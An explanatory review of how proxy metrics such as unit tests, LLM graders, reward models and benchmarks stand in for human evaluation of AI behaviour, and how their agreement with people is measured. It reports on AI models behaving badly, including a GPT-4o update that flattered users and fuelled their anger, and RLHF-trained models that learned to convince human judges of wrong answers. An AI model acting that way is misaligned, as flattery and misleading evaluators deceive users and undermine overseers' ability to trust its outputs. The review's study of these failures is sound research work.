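# Proxy Metrics in Place of Human Evaluation of AI Behaviour, and When They Stay Valid

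## What is a proxy metric, and why is one used in place of human judgement?

A proxy metric, or proxy, is an easier-to-obtain measurement that people use in place of one they trust more but cannot take in every case, called the primary measure. Climate scientists use the width of tree rings to reconstruct past climates, and economists use income per head as a proxy for quality of life. Developers of AI systems face the same problem when they want to know how a system behaves, for instance whether a chatbot gives honest advice or only flatters. Their primary measure is usually the judgement of qualified people, and they can rarely pay for as much of it as they need.

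Search engine researchers have long worked with this gap. In *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026) distinguish a system's actual effectiveness, which is how well it serves the person searching, from its apparent effectiveness, which is the score an evaluation gives it. An evaluation is valid to the degree that the two agree. The researchers call the best possible judge a "gold" assessor, someone who knows the subject and had the need behind the query. Any other judge, whether a crowd worker or a language model, is already a substitute.

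Evaluators therefore have to decide which measurement is primary, and some state their choice. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of tasks from professional work, uses head-to-head comparison by human experts as its primary metric and also offers an experimental automated grader. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, treats expert ratings as the quantity of interest and a language model's ratings as cheap auxiliary data. Kim objects to the common practice of no longer using experts once a single check shows that the model agrees with them well enough.

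### What human judgement costs

In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had professional linguists mark the errors in English–Russian translations, and used the hours this took to estimate the time and cost for 10,000 translations. One pass by one expert would take about 3,542 hours and cost $48,920, or roughly 21 minutes and five dollars per translation. A language model doing the job in a single call would cost between $20 and $385 for the whole batch, depending on the model. The figures for the expert leave out recruitment and training, much of which a team has to repeat for each new pair of languages.

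Conversations take even longer to judge because somebody has to listen to them. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) gives a rough internal estimate that three raters' work on 100 five-minute sessions takes about 35 hours a week, while two automated judges cost a few dollars. The paper emphasizes volume more than money. If the automated judges rated sessions first and people spot-checked the results, the same team could cover 1,000 sessions a week.

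The records that reviewers must read have also grown. AI agents now work for hours or days on a task, calling tools and handing parts of the job to other agents. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines one run in which an agent researched a machine-learning problem and wrote it up as a paper. The run produced 13 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), most of them from 79 sub-agents. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 650 hours to read it all, and would have to know the subject well enough to connect events far apart in the transcript.

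Human evaluation also has to be repeated as models change. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each combining many smaller changes that staff had tested separately. Pilditch and colleagues note that new agents have since been released more often, which leaves less time to examine each one.

Rare behaviours are even harder to measure by human review. Suppose an assistant encourages a dangerous plan in one conversation out of 10,000. Reviewers would have to read about 30,000 random conversations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. At five minutes each, that would take 2,500 hours, and reviewers could infer very little about the true rate from one case.

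### The main kinds of proxy

The strictest kind of proxy metric is the exact check, which a computer can run without interpreting anything. The usual example is a unit test, a short program that runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, uses such tests to decide whether an AI system's fix counts as correct. The maintainers of those projects consider more than test results before they accept a change. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR had four maintainers review 296 AI-written changes. Even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, they would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected code was only untidy, but some broke other parts of the program or failed to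 fix the problem. The systems dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after criticism, so the result is better evidence about the tests as a proxy than about what AI can do.

Most behaviour has no exact check, so developers use a grader, a large language model (LLM) that they instruct to score or compare outputs. It is often called an LLM judge. The grader receives the output with some context, typically a written marking rubric, and may choose the better of two replies or give a single reply a mark from 1 to 5. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested graders that mark single replies, using student essays and biology answers, among other material. They estimate that their best grader cost less than a thousandth as much as non-expert people and was at least as accurate, though only three people graded each set and the cost figure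 is rough. Agreement between graders and experts varies a good deal with the task.

A reward model also scores outputs, but it learns how to score from human choices. People see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A training procedure then adjusts the model until its scores predict the picks, commonly under this rule:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the scores of the two replies. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means that people should prefer A about 73% of the time. The finished model can score a million new replies without anyone reading them. Its scores reflect what the raters picked, including their weaknesses: if they tended to pick the reply that agreed with them, agreement earns a higher score.

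Benchmark scores condense a system's results on a fixed set of tasks into one number, which readers take as a sign of how the system will do on other tasks. The set may be a poor sample of those other tasks, or it may be faulty. Hyperlinks help web search a great deal, but Thomas and colleagues recall that several teams in an early series of trials concluded that they did nothing for search quality. The test tasks did not resemble what people do on the web. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, in which the company judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken. The best models' pass rate had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the audit is right, some of those passes must have been on broken tasks.

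Finally, early user signals are data on how people respond to a product as they use it, such as clicks, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and abandoned searches. Unlike hired raters' judgements, they come from people using the product for their own needs. But a click reflects a momentary reaction, and users may well press thumbs-up after a chatbot flatters them.

### An example in numbers

Suppose a team runs an assistant and wants to know what share of its replies are sound, meaning free of unearned agreement with the user. A panel of experts can settle whether any one reply is sound, at $8 a label, and would pass 65% of all replies. The team also has a grader that costs 2 cents a reply. For 10,000 replies, the panel would cost $80,000 and the grader $200. These numbers and the accuracy figures below are invented, though the prices per reply are not far from those Popov and colleagues give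 for translation.

Two figures describe the grader's accuracy. Its sensitivity is the share of truly sound replies that it passes, here 0.90. Its specificity is the share of truly unsound replies that it fails, here 0.95. Out of 10,000 replies, the team would see the following:

| Panel's verdict | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 5,850 | 650 | 6,500 |
| Unsound | 175 | 3,325 | 3,500 |
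| Total | 6,025 | 3,975 | 10,000 |

The grader agrees with the panel on almost 92% of replies, but its pass rate is 60.25%, nearly five points below the true 65%. The rate is too low because the grader wrongly fails 650 sound replies and wrongly passes only 175 unsound ones. Grading more replies, even a million, would narrow the margin of error but would not remove this bias.

Exact checks also err in both directions. OpenAI's list of faults in SWE-Bench Pro includes tests so strict that they reject working solutions, which lowers sensitivity, and tests that check so little that incomplete solutions pass, which lowers specificity.

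Another common summary is the correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two measurements rise and fall together. A correlation of 0 means they have no linear relationship. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the correlation between grader and panel in the table is 0.83. This figure depends on the share of replies that are sound as well as on the grader. If 95% of the replies were sound, a grader with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a correlation of only 0.53, because the panel's verdicts would vary much less.

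### Measuring, choosing and training

If a team is using the proxy only to measure one system, the score itself must be accurate. In the example, the team's estimate would be off by nearly five points.

Choosing between systems is less demanding in one respect, because the grader only has to rank them correctly. If a new version of the assistant gives sound replies 70% of the time, the same grader will pass 64.5% of them. The pass rates are wrong for both versions, and the measured gap between them is 4.25 points instead of 5, but the better version still scores higher. This works only if the grader is equally accurate on both versions. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, therefore treats agreement on single outputs, the ranking of whole models and the prediction of a change's effect as separate claims, each with its own evidence.

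Developers also use proxies to choose among the outputs of a single system. In best-of-n, the system drafts n replies to the same prompt and the user receives the one that the proxy scores highest. Suppose the system writes four drafts, and the team sends one that the grader passes, or a random one if none pass. If every draft had the same 65% chance of being sound and the grader's mistakes were random, eight cents of grading would raise the share of sound replies that users receive from 65% to about 95%. But the grader's mistakes are probably not random, since a grader that misses a certain style of flattery will miss it in draft after draft.

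Proxy metrics are also used in training, where they change the system itself. In the usual loop, as OpenAI describes it, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. When the ratings come from a reward model trained on people's choices, the method is called training on human preferences, or reinforcement learning from human feedback. Graders can also supply the ratings. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that developers began using graders both to compare models and to provide rewards in training once the graders' verdicts seemed close enough to people's on many open-ended tasks.

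OpenAI used proxies in all three ways for an update to GPT-4o, which it released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later because the model had become markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger. Among other changes, the company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a training reward. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The update generally did well on OpenAI's standing evaluations, which the company describes as a proxy for usefulness, but none of those it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. A few expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Their remarks were a small, informal sample of the primary measure, human judgement, but OpenAI relied on the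 proxies and released the update.

Two social scientists had described the danger half a century earlier. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it as a means of control. In 1976 the American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the processes it is meant to monitor. His example was the school achievement test, which he thought was a good indicator of what pupils know when teachers aim at general competence, but a bad one when they teach to raise scores.

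## How closely do automated graders agree with people?

Before a team relies on a grader, it usually has people label a sample of outputs, runs the grader on the same sample and compares the results. Published comparisons range from near-perfect agreement to little better than chance. Some of this variation comes from differences between tasks, and some from how researchers measure agreement.

### Measures of agreement

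The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of outputs on which the grader and the people give the same verdict. In the running example it is almost 92%, but part of that is luck. The panel passes 65% of replies and the grader 60.25%, so if the grader handed out its passes at random, the two would still agree on about 53% of replies. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

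For the example, this gives (0.9175 − 0.531) / (1 − 0.531), or 0.82. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Many papers describe their kappas with labels that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, such as "substantial" for values above 0.6. These labels are only a convention, and a "substantial" kappa may still be too low for a particular use.

Raw agreement misleads most when the behaviour of interest is rare. If 5% of replies are unsound, a grader that passes everything agrees with the panel 95% of the time, and its kappa is 0. The running example's grader passes 90% of sound replies (its sensitivity) and fails 95% of unsound ones (its specificity), yet its raw agreement would be only 90%:

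| Unsound replies | Grader's raw agreement | Grader's kappa | Share of its flags that are right | Raw agreement if everything passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 92% | 0.82 | 84% | 65% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.45 | 33% | 95% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.14 | 9% | 99% |

In the last row, 10,000 replies include 100 unsound ones, and the grader flags 95 of them. It also wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900 sound replies, so only 95 of its 1,085 flags are right. Kappa decreases from the top row to the bottom, although the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A kappa from a sample with many unsound replies therefore does not apply to ordinary traffic, and it helps to report sensitivity and specificity separately.

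Researchers often report the correlation between a grader's marks and people's marks. Pearson's version measures how well a straight line fits the two sets of marks, and Spearman's compares only their rank order. Neither detects a constant error, so a grader that gives every reply one point too many can still correlate perfectly with people's marks. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) compared GPT-5's marks with human labels on 40 answers. It reported a Pearson correlation of 0.72, a Spearman correlation of 0.75, and a kappa of 0.70 with partial credit for near misses. It also found that 87.5% of the marks were within half a point of the human label. This last figure looks the best, but the marks ran from 0 to 1, so half a point was half the scale.

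A team that only wants to pick the best system can check whether the grader ranks systems as people do. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol graded factual answers from four models and ranked the models in the same order as three human annotators. A random order of four models would match one time in 24, so the matching order alone is modest evidence. But the grader's individual verdicts also matched the annotators' 90–93% of the time, with kappas of 0.82 to 0.88.

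An automated grader's average score can match people's even when its individual verdicts do not, because errors in opposite directions cancel. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy. GPT-5.4 and human raters scored whether the retrieved documents supported the chatbot's answers. Their average scores were 1.67 and 1.63 out of 2, but their agreement on individual answers was weaker, with a kappa of only 0.40. The grader estimated the average well on that sample, but the team could not rely on it to identify the bad answers.

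### Comparing a grader with one member of the panel

These measures don't show how much agreement is enough. People also disagree with each other, so even a good expert would score below 100%. Researchers therefore often compare how much the grader agrees with people with how much people agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests AI assistants for undesirable behaviour and is close to the running example, makes this comparison well. Its grader agreed with individual annotators on 86.7% of labels (kappa 0.71), and the annotators agreed with each other on 88.9% (kappa 0.76).

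Many papers instead compare the grader's agreement with the majority vote of several people to the agreement between two individuals. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) warns that this comparison is not symmetric, because a majority vote removes some individual error. Suppose three experts are each right 85% of the time, independently, on yes-or-no questions. Any two will agree on about 75% of items. A grader exactly as good as one expert will agree with their majority on about 81%, so it will look better than the experts.

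Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a fairer comparison. They ask whether the grader matches a group of people as well as a left-out member of the group does. At least three people label the same random sample, usually 50 to 100 items, and the grader labels it too. The test then runs as follows:

1. Leave out one person. For each item, find the share of the remaining people who agree with the grader, and the share who agree with the left-out person. If the labels are marks on a scale, use the distance from the others' marks instead.
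2. Count how often the grader does at least as well as the left-out person, and how often the person does at least as well as the grader. Ties count for both.
3. Use a t-test to check whether the grader's share is greater than the person's share minus a margin. The margin allows for the higher cost of people: the researchers use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
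4. Repeat this with each person left out, and correct for the number of tests. The grader passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose the running example's team tests its grader on 100 replies and leaves out one expert. The grader and the expert tie on 80 replies, the grader does better on 8 and the expert does better on 12. The grader's share is 0.88 and the expert's is 0.92. With a margin of 0.2, the grader wins easily (t = −3.6), although the expert did slightly better. With a margin of 0.1, it would not win on the same data (t = −1.3). A pass therefore means that the grader is good enough for its price, judged by a margin the researchers chose beforehand.

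Calderon and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of the datasets with at least one type of prompt. Results also varied within a single dataset. For images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on colour, but the models struggled to judge whether a lesion was asymmetrical or had an irregular border. The models date from 2024, so the procedure is now more informative than the pass rates.

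The test requires the same people to label every item, which rules out much crowd work. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) removes this requirement by swapping individual labels instead of whole people. It draws a random sample of the items, with repeats allowed, and takes three human labels for each. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa that suits panels, then replaces one of the three labels on every item with the grader's and calculates alpha again. It does this 300 times. The grader passes if the swap raises disagreement by less than 10% in at least 95% of the rounds. For example, if the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, and alpha after the swap must stay above 0.56.

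In simulations with known right answers and 200 items, the test accepted 98% of graders that were more accurate than the simulated people and under 5% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of the more accurate graders. Across 18 models and 20 real datasets, 71 of the 201 combinations tested passed (35%). The pass rate rises to 47% if each model can use the prompting technique that worked best for it, but that gives each model several attempts. Every model passed on sentiment in restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where people agreed almost perfectly (alpha 0.90) and the best mixed panel reached 0.61.

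One real dataset of labelled photographs came with known answers. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate on it as the average person. Eight of those nine passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

The loss permitted by Omar and colleagues' test grows with human disagreement, so even a grader that answers at random can pass when people's alpha is below 0.1. They recommend the test only where alpha is at least 0.2. Other comparisons with a divided panel need the same caution. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a grader did at least as well as a left-out person 84% of the time and agreed with the majority on 72% of items. But two people agreed on only 56% of items, with an alpha of 0.12, so there was little shared judgement for the grader to match.

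### Agreement by task

The best-known figure comes from the 2023 study that introduced MT-Bench, a set of questions for comparing chatbots. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that strong models in that study agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks. The treatment of ties affects agreement considerably. In the MT-Bench data that Calderon and colleagues used, a tie was a third possible verdict. Experts agreed with each other on 66% of comparisons, and GPT-4o agreed with the expert majority on 68%. No model passed the Alternative Annotator Test on these data.

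Even newer models often disagree with people about open-ended preferences. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, had GPT-5.2 judge 39,716 pairs of replies from Arena, a website where users vote between two chatbots. Leaving out ties, it matched 68% of the votes. Each vote records one user's choice, so some of the disagreement reflects personal taste or carelessness. Agreement was higher, at 72%, on the pairs that included GPT-4-1106-Preview. But users chose that model in 76% of those pairs, so always picking it would have matched more votes than GPT-5.2 did. The correlation between GPT-5.2's choices and the users' votes on those pairs was only 0.18.

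*LLMAdBench* (2026) tests whether graders can predict which of two replies people prefer when both contain advertising, with ties allowed. The best off-the-shelf graders matched people on 48–50% of items. A small model that the researchers trained on human preferences did better than a majority vote of eight larger or newer graders without that training, which suggests that those eight lacked information about what these people wanted.

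A grader can also agree well with people on one generation of outputs and badly on the next. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by models that reason at length before writing with stories by models that do not. People preferred the reasoning model 55% of the time, while the automated grader preferred it in 59 of 60 pairs. The same grading method had agreed strongly with people on the stories its developers first used to test it.

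Medical answers are a harder case because physicians often disagree about them. In OpenAI's HealthBench, an automated grader checks answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians. OpenAI compares the grader's verdicts with physicians' using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 as the grader, while physicians compared with each other scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) argues that the grader's score mainly reflects disagreement among physicians, which affects about 22.5% of cases and limits how well any grader could score.

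That argument does not establish that the grader has reached the limit. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, makes a more direct comparison, though on a small sample of 52 of the original cases. Its graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 on a closely related measure, close to but somewhat below the 0.728 that the physicians scored against each other.

Graders agree with people much more closely when the judgement is about something definite. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) gave graders the relevant facts and asked whether an AI agent had lied. GPT-5.1 agreed with people on 92.8% of labels, with a kappa of 0.82, and people rejected 9.3% of the cases it labelled as lies. The check used two sets of 30 items, and estimates from sets that small can be unstable. Another grader, GPT-5.4 mini, had a kappa of 0.58 on one set and 0.86 on the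 other.

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three automated graders and three people assessed AI-written legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The graders matched 96–98% of the people's simple labels for whether something occurred in the text, but their marks for quality correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the people's average. The people themselves agreed very little about how comprehensive the reasoning was (alpha 0.09), so the low correlations were partly due to inconsistency in the human marks.

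METR has twice compared test results for code with human review. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the project maintainers' tests on 38% of its tasks. METR's staff reviewed some of the agent's changes and found none that a project could accept as it stood. The study was small, covering one model on 18 tasks.

In the larger follow-up in March 2026, maintainers reviewed changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, and they accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that 34% became 50%. The adjusted acceptance rate was still on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. Nearly all the tests' errors were in passing changes that maintainers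 rejected. The tests had wrongly failed a valid change in only one of the 27 problems for which maintainers looked at failed changes.

The overly strict tests in SWE-Bench Pro instead reject some valid solutions. OpenAI explains that programmers write such tests to confirm one particular change, not to cover every valid solution.

Safety graders have done worst on outputs from adversarial tests, in which researchers try to make a model misbehave. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) compared four published graders with people on 6,642 labelled outputs. On average, the graders were only slightly better than chance at telling harmful outputs from harmless ones, though earlier checks had found high agreement with people. The researchers attribute this to differences between the outputs in those checks and the ones that adversarial tests produce. Their sample was unusually difficult because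 it included only outputs that another automated grader had already flagged as harmful, and people judged just 1,437 of them harmful. Graders are probably much more accurate on ordinary conversations, but adversarial tests use the flagged outputs to calculate how often a model misbehaved.

### Known biases and the effect of set-up

Some of a grader's errors are systematic rather than random. The easiest of these to detect is position bias, where the choice between two replies depends on which comes first. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had three small models judge 1,120 pairs in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs, Qwen3-4B on 44% and Llama 3 8B on 76%. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, where all the replies came from the same model.

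These figures somewhat overstate position bias, since a grader may also change its verdict when it sees the same order twice. *LLMAdBench* estimated the effect of order separately for the newer GPT-5.4 and could not distinguish it from zero. Running both orders and combining the verdicts is a simple safeguard, though it doubles the number of gradings.

Length bias, a preference for longer replies, is also well known. Its size is harder to establish because a longer reply may be more complete, so simply penalising length could introduce a new error. The study of stories traced part of its grader's preference to surface style, but style too explained only some of the gap between the grader's judgements and people's.

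Graders may also favour their own writing, as earlier studies found. Later work linked this preference to how familiar the text is to the model, so the bias could extend to other models that write in a similar way. The effect did not appear in *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents recognise when they should not act. GPT-5.4 gave the related model GPT-5.5 a score of 52.6%, while graders from two other companies gave it 51.2% and 55.2%. GPT-5.4 also agreed with the human majority on 97.1% of 277 responses. However, whether an agent acted is a fairly factual question, so style has less room to influence the grade than it would in a comparison of essays.

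Leniency is another recurring problem. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), a study of suggestions for improving the design of websites and apps, GPT-5.4 gave a favourable verdict in 43% of the cases where people did not. The researchers raised its kappa from 0.40 to 0.48, and GPT-5.5 later reached 0.59, compared with 0.72 between experts. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, GPT-5.4 marked correctness 0.2 points higher than people did on the two-point scale, and its kappa was only 0.14.

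Checking one automated grader against another may not reveal such errors. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) found that GPT-5 agreed less with people (kappa of 0.68) than with two other graders (0.82 to 0.83).

Teams can improve a grader considerably by changing how they run it. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a grader marks four replies and must give the best one the highest mark. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 71.7% of questions with one mark per reply. Adding a sentence about what mattered for that kind of question raised this to 74.7%. Averaging eight marks per reply raised it to 81.5%, and both changes together raised it to 83.6%.

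Part of the improvement came from fewer ties, which the benchmark counts as errors. Ties fell from 20.4% of questions to 4.5% when the researchers averaged eight marks. Averaging reduces random variation, but not a consistent bias such as a preference for flattering replies.

A newer model is not always a better grader either. In *CultureConverse* (2026), which tests how well assistants handle the cultures of East and Southeast Asia, 90.1% of GPT-5 mini's marks were within one point of the marks people gave. For the newer GPT-5.4 mini, the figure was 65.6%, mostly because it marked too harshly. A team that replaces its grader with a newer version therefore needs to compare the new grader's marks with people's again.

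## How sound is the human judgement used as the standard?

Human ratings are measurements and contain errors, though the expert panel's verdict in the running example has so far counted as the truth about each reply. Two experts may mark the same reply differently, and one expert may mark it differently on another day. The reliability of a set of ratings is the share of their variation that comes from real differences between the outputs rather than from error. If the raters are interchangeable, the reliability of a single rating is also the expected correlation between two raters' marks.

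In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), where people rated AI interpretations of what others had said, single ratings had a reliability of only 0.49 to 0.55. Reliability also depends on what people are rating. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated chatbots' emotional support. They agreed well about soothing (kappa 0.80) but much less about endorsement (0.40), and endorsement is probably closer to what the running example's panel has to judge.

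### How rating errors lower the correlation

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman described how errors in either of two measurements weaken the correlation between them, an effect called attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(human reliability × proxy reliability)

Suppose the team's experts mark replies for soundness on a ten-point scale, with a reliability of 0.6. Even a perfectly reliable proxy with a true correlation of 1 would show a correlation with the experts' marks of at most √0.6, or about 0.77. If the team's grader correlates with those marks at 0.62 and gives each reply the same mark every time, its estimated true correlation is 0.62 / 0.77, or about 0.80.

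A low ceiling does not explain every low correlation. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) compared a model's estimates of how safe streets look with people's ratings and found a correlation of 0.26. Noise in the ratings limited the correlation to at most 0.74, and correcting for that raises the figure only to about 0.36. The correction depends on a good estimate of reliability (a poor one can produce a "true" correlation above 1), and it assumes that the grader's errors are unrelated to the raters'. Noise also lowers correlations computed from records of past product launches, where both measures of each change are noisy.

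Averaging several raters makes the human measure more reliable. If r is the reliability of one rating, the average of k independent raters has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). At $8 a label, the team would face these choices:

| Experts per reply | Cost per reply | Reliability of the average | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 3 | $24 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
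| 5 | $40 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 10 | $80 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Averaging ratings helps most when single ratings are unreliable. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) found that one rater's marks for the fluency of second-language speech had a reliability of 0.37, while the average of 80 raters' marks had a reliability of 0.98.

According to the formulas, a grader can correlate more highly with human experts than the experts do with each other. Two experts whose ratings each have a reliability of 0.6 correlate at 0.6 with each other, but a perfect grader would correlate at 0.77 with either of them and more highly with their average. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) treats the agreement between people as the practical ceiling for a grader, which is lower than the ceiling the formulas give.

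As with majority votes, a grader compared with the average of several raters has an advantage over individual raters compared with each other. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a grader correlated at 0.715 with the average of 16 experts, while pairs of experts correlated at only 0.158. The formulas imply that a typical expert would correlate at about 0.34 with the average of the other 15. That is a fairer comparison for the grader than 0.158, and the grader's correlation is still much higher.

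### Errors that raters share

Averaging cancels errors only if they differ from rater to rater. If all raters tend to overrate confident replies, their average will overrate them too:

typical error of the average = √(shared error² + individual error² / k)

If each rater has an individual error of 1 point and all raters share an error of 0.3 points, a single rating is typically off by 1.04 points and the average of 25 ratings by 0.36. Adding more raters cannot bring the error below 0.3. Reliability figures do not reveal the shared error, because raters who make the same mistake agree with each other. A grader that also makes this mistake will agree with them more closely than a grader without it.

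An answer's confident tone is a well-documented source of errors that human judges share. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), researchers instructed models to answer more or less assertively. Crowd workers reported fewer factual errors than experts found, and the gap was wider for assertive answers. *Style Over Substance* (2023) concluded that crowd workers seldom checked facts and that experts checked them imperfectly.

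Fluent writing may also mislead evaluators. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) draws on psychological research showing that people tend to take a statement as true when it is easy to process. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) gave credit to dense answers with many references, even when the references were irrelevant or not credible.

A preference for longer answers is as hard to interpret in people's ratings as in graders'. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes between answers of different lengths, but the lowest-rated models often gave very short answers.

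For the running example, the most worrying bias is that people prefer replies that agree with them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) lists this among the known biases in human ratings. Experts on a panel may be less susceptible than the user because they judge replies to somebody else, but they could still miss flattery of opinions they share.

Better-qualified raters can reduce shared error, but only if a team can identify them. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people whether "they" in a sentence referred to one person or several. Crowd workers who declared expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time, about the same as those who did not (69.0%). Students the researchers recruited locally were right 80.8% of the time. The paper suggests that the crowd-work platform had not made clear what expertise in "English language" meant.

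### Training on human approval

If raters reward a confident tone, a model trained on their approval may learn to sound confident. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether such training makes a model more convincing without making it more correct. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

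People approved 6 to 9 percentage points more of the models' answers and 14 points more of their programs after the models were trained, but correctness barely rose. On questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another.

The programming task also shows how a human standard can favour a worse proxy. The judges were computer science and engineering students, who tended to check programs with a few simple tests. Their verdicts correlated at 0.59 with whether a program passed the benchmark's two easiest tests, but at only 0.49 with whether it passed all of them. A team choosing between these two measures by agreement with the students would have picked the two easy tests.

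Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious faults in the training. The software cut the stories so short that in about 86–88% of cases the model lacked the information it needed to answer, and the reward model did not see the story at all. The model could therefore learn to sound right even though it could hardly learn to answer correctly. Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three set-ups and switched to a newer base model that reasoned before answering. The new model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but they did not repeat the human study.

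Wen and colleagues reply, in a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that many developers shorten inputs in this way. They say they hid the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to read a long source. On that reading, the experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a model can become more convincing without becoming more correct if the judges who reward it cannot check its answers. The experiment does not show how often ordinary training has this effect. The critics accept that it has happened in products trained on user feedback, and OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update used such feedback.

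People may judge an AI's arguments partly by how helpful it has been before. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people and language models tried to persuade participants of true and false answers. Arguing for the truth gave the clearest advantage to human persuaders. Language models became more persuasive when they had a history of giving helpful advice, but people did not. A rater who has found an assistant useful may therefore be slower to notice when it is wrong.

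### When more than one rating is defensible

Raters can disagree without any of them being wrong. Suppose the assistant praises a user's business plan warmly and then mentions one serious risk. An expert might reasonably call the reply sound or unsound, depending on how much praise counts as unearned. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most evaluations make each rater pick a single option (a forced choice), so they don't record whether the rater would have accepted another.

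Forcing experts to pick one label can change which grader looks best. Suppose six of ten experts label the business-plan reply "sound" and four label it "unsound", but three of the six would have accepted either label. Seven experts then consider "unsound" reasonable, so a team that wants to hold back any reply that at least half the panel could reasonably call unsound should hold this one back. A grader that fails the reply makes the right decision, but scoring it against the majority label counts that decision as a mistake.

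Guerdan and colleagues propose several remedies:

- Add a clearly defined "maybe" option, or a "tie" when raters compare two outputs, so that the available options cover every case.
- Otherwise, let raters select every option they find reasonable. For each option, compare the share of people who select it with how often the grader does, and average the squared differences.
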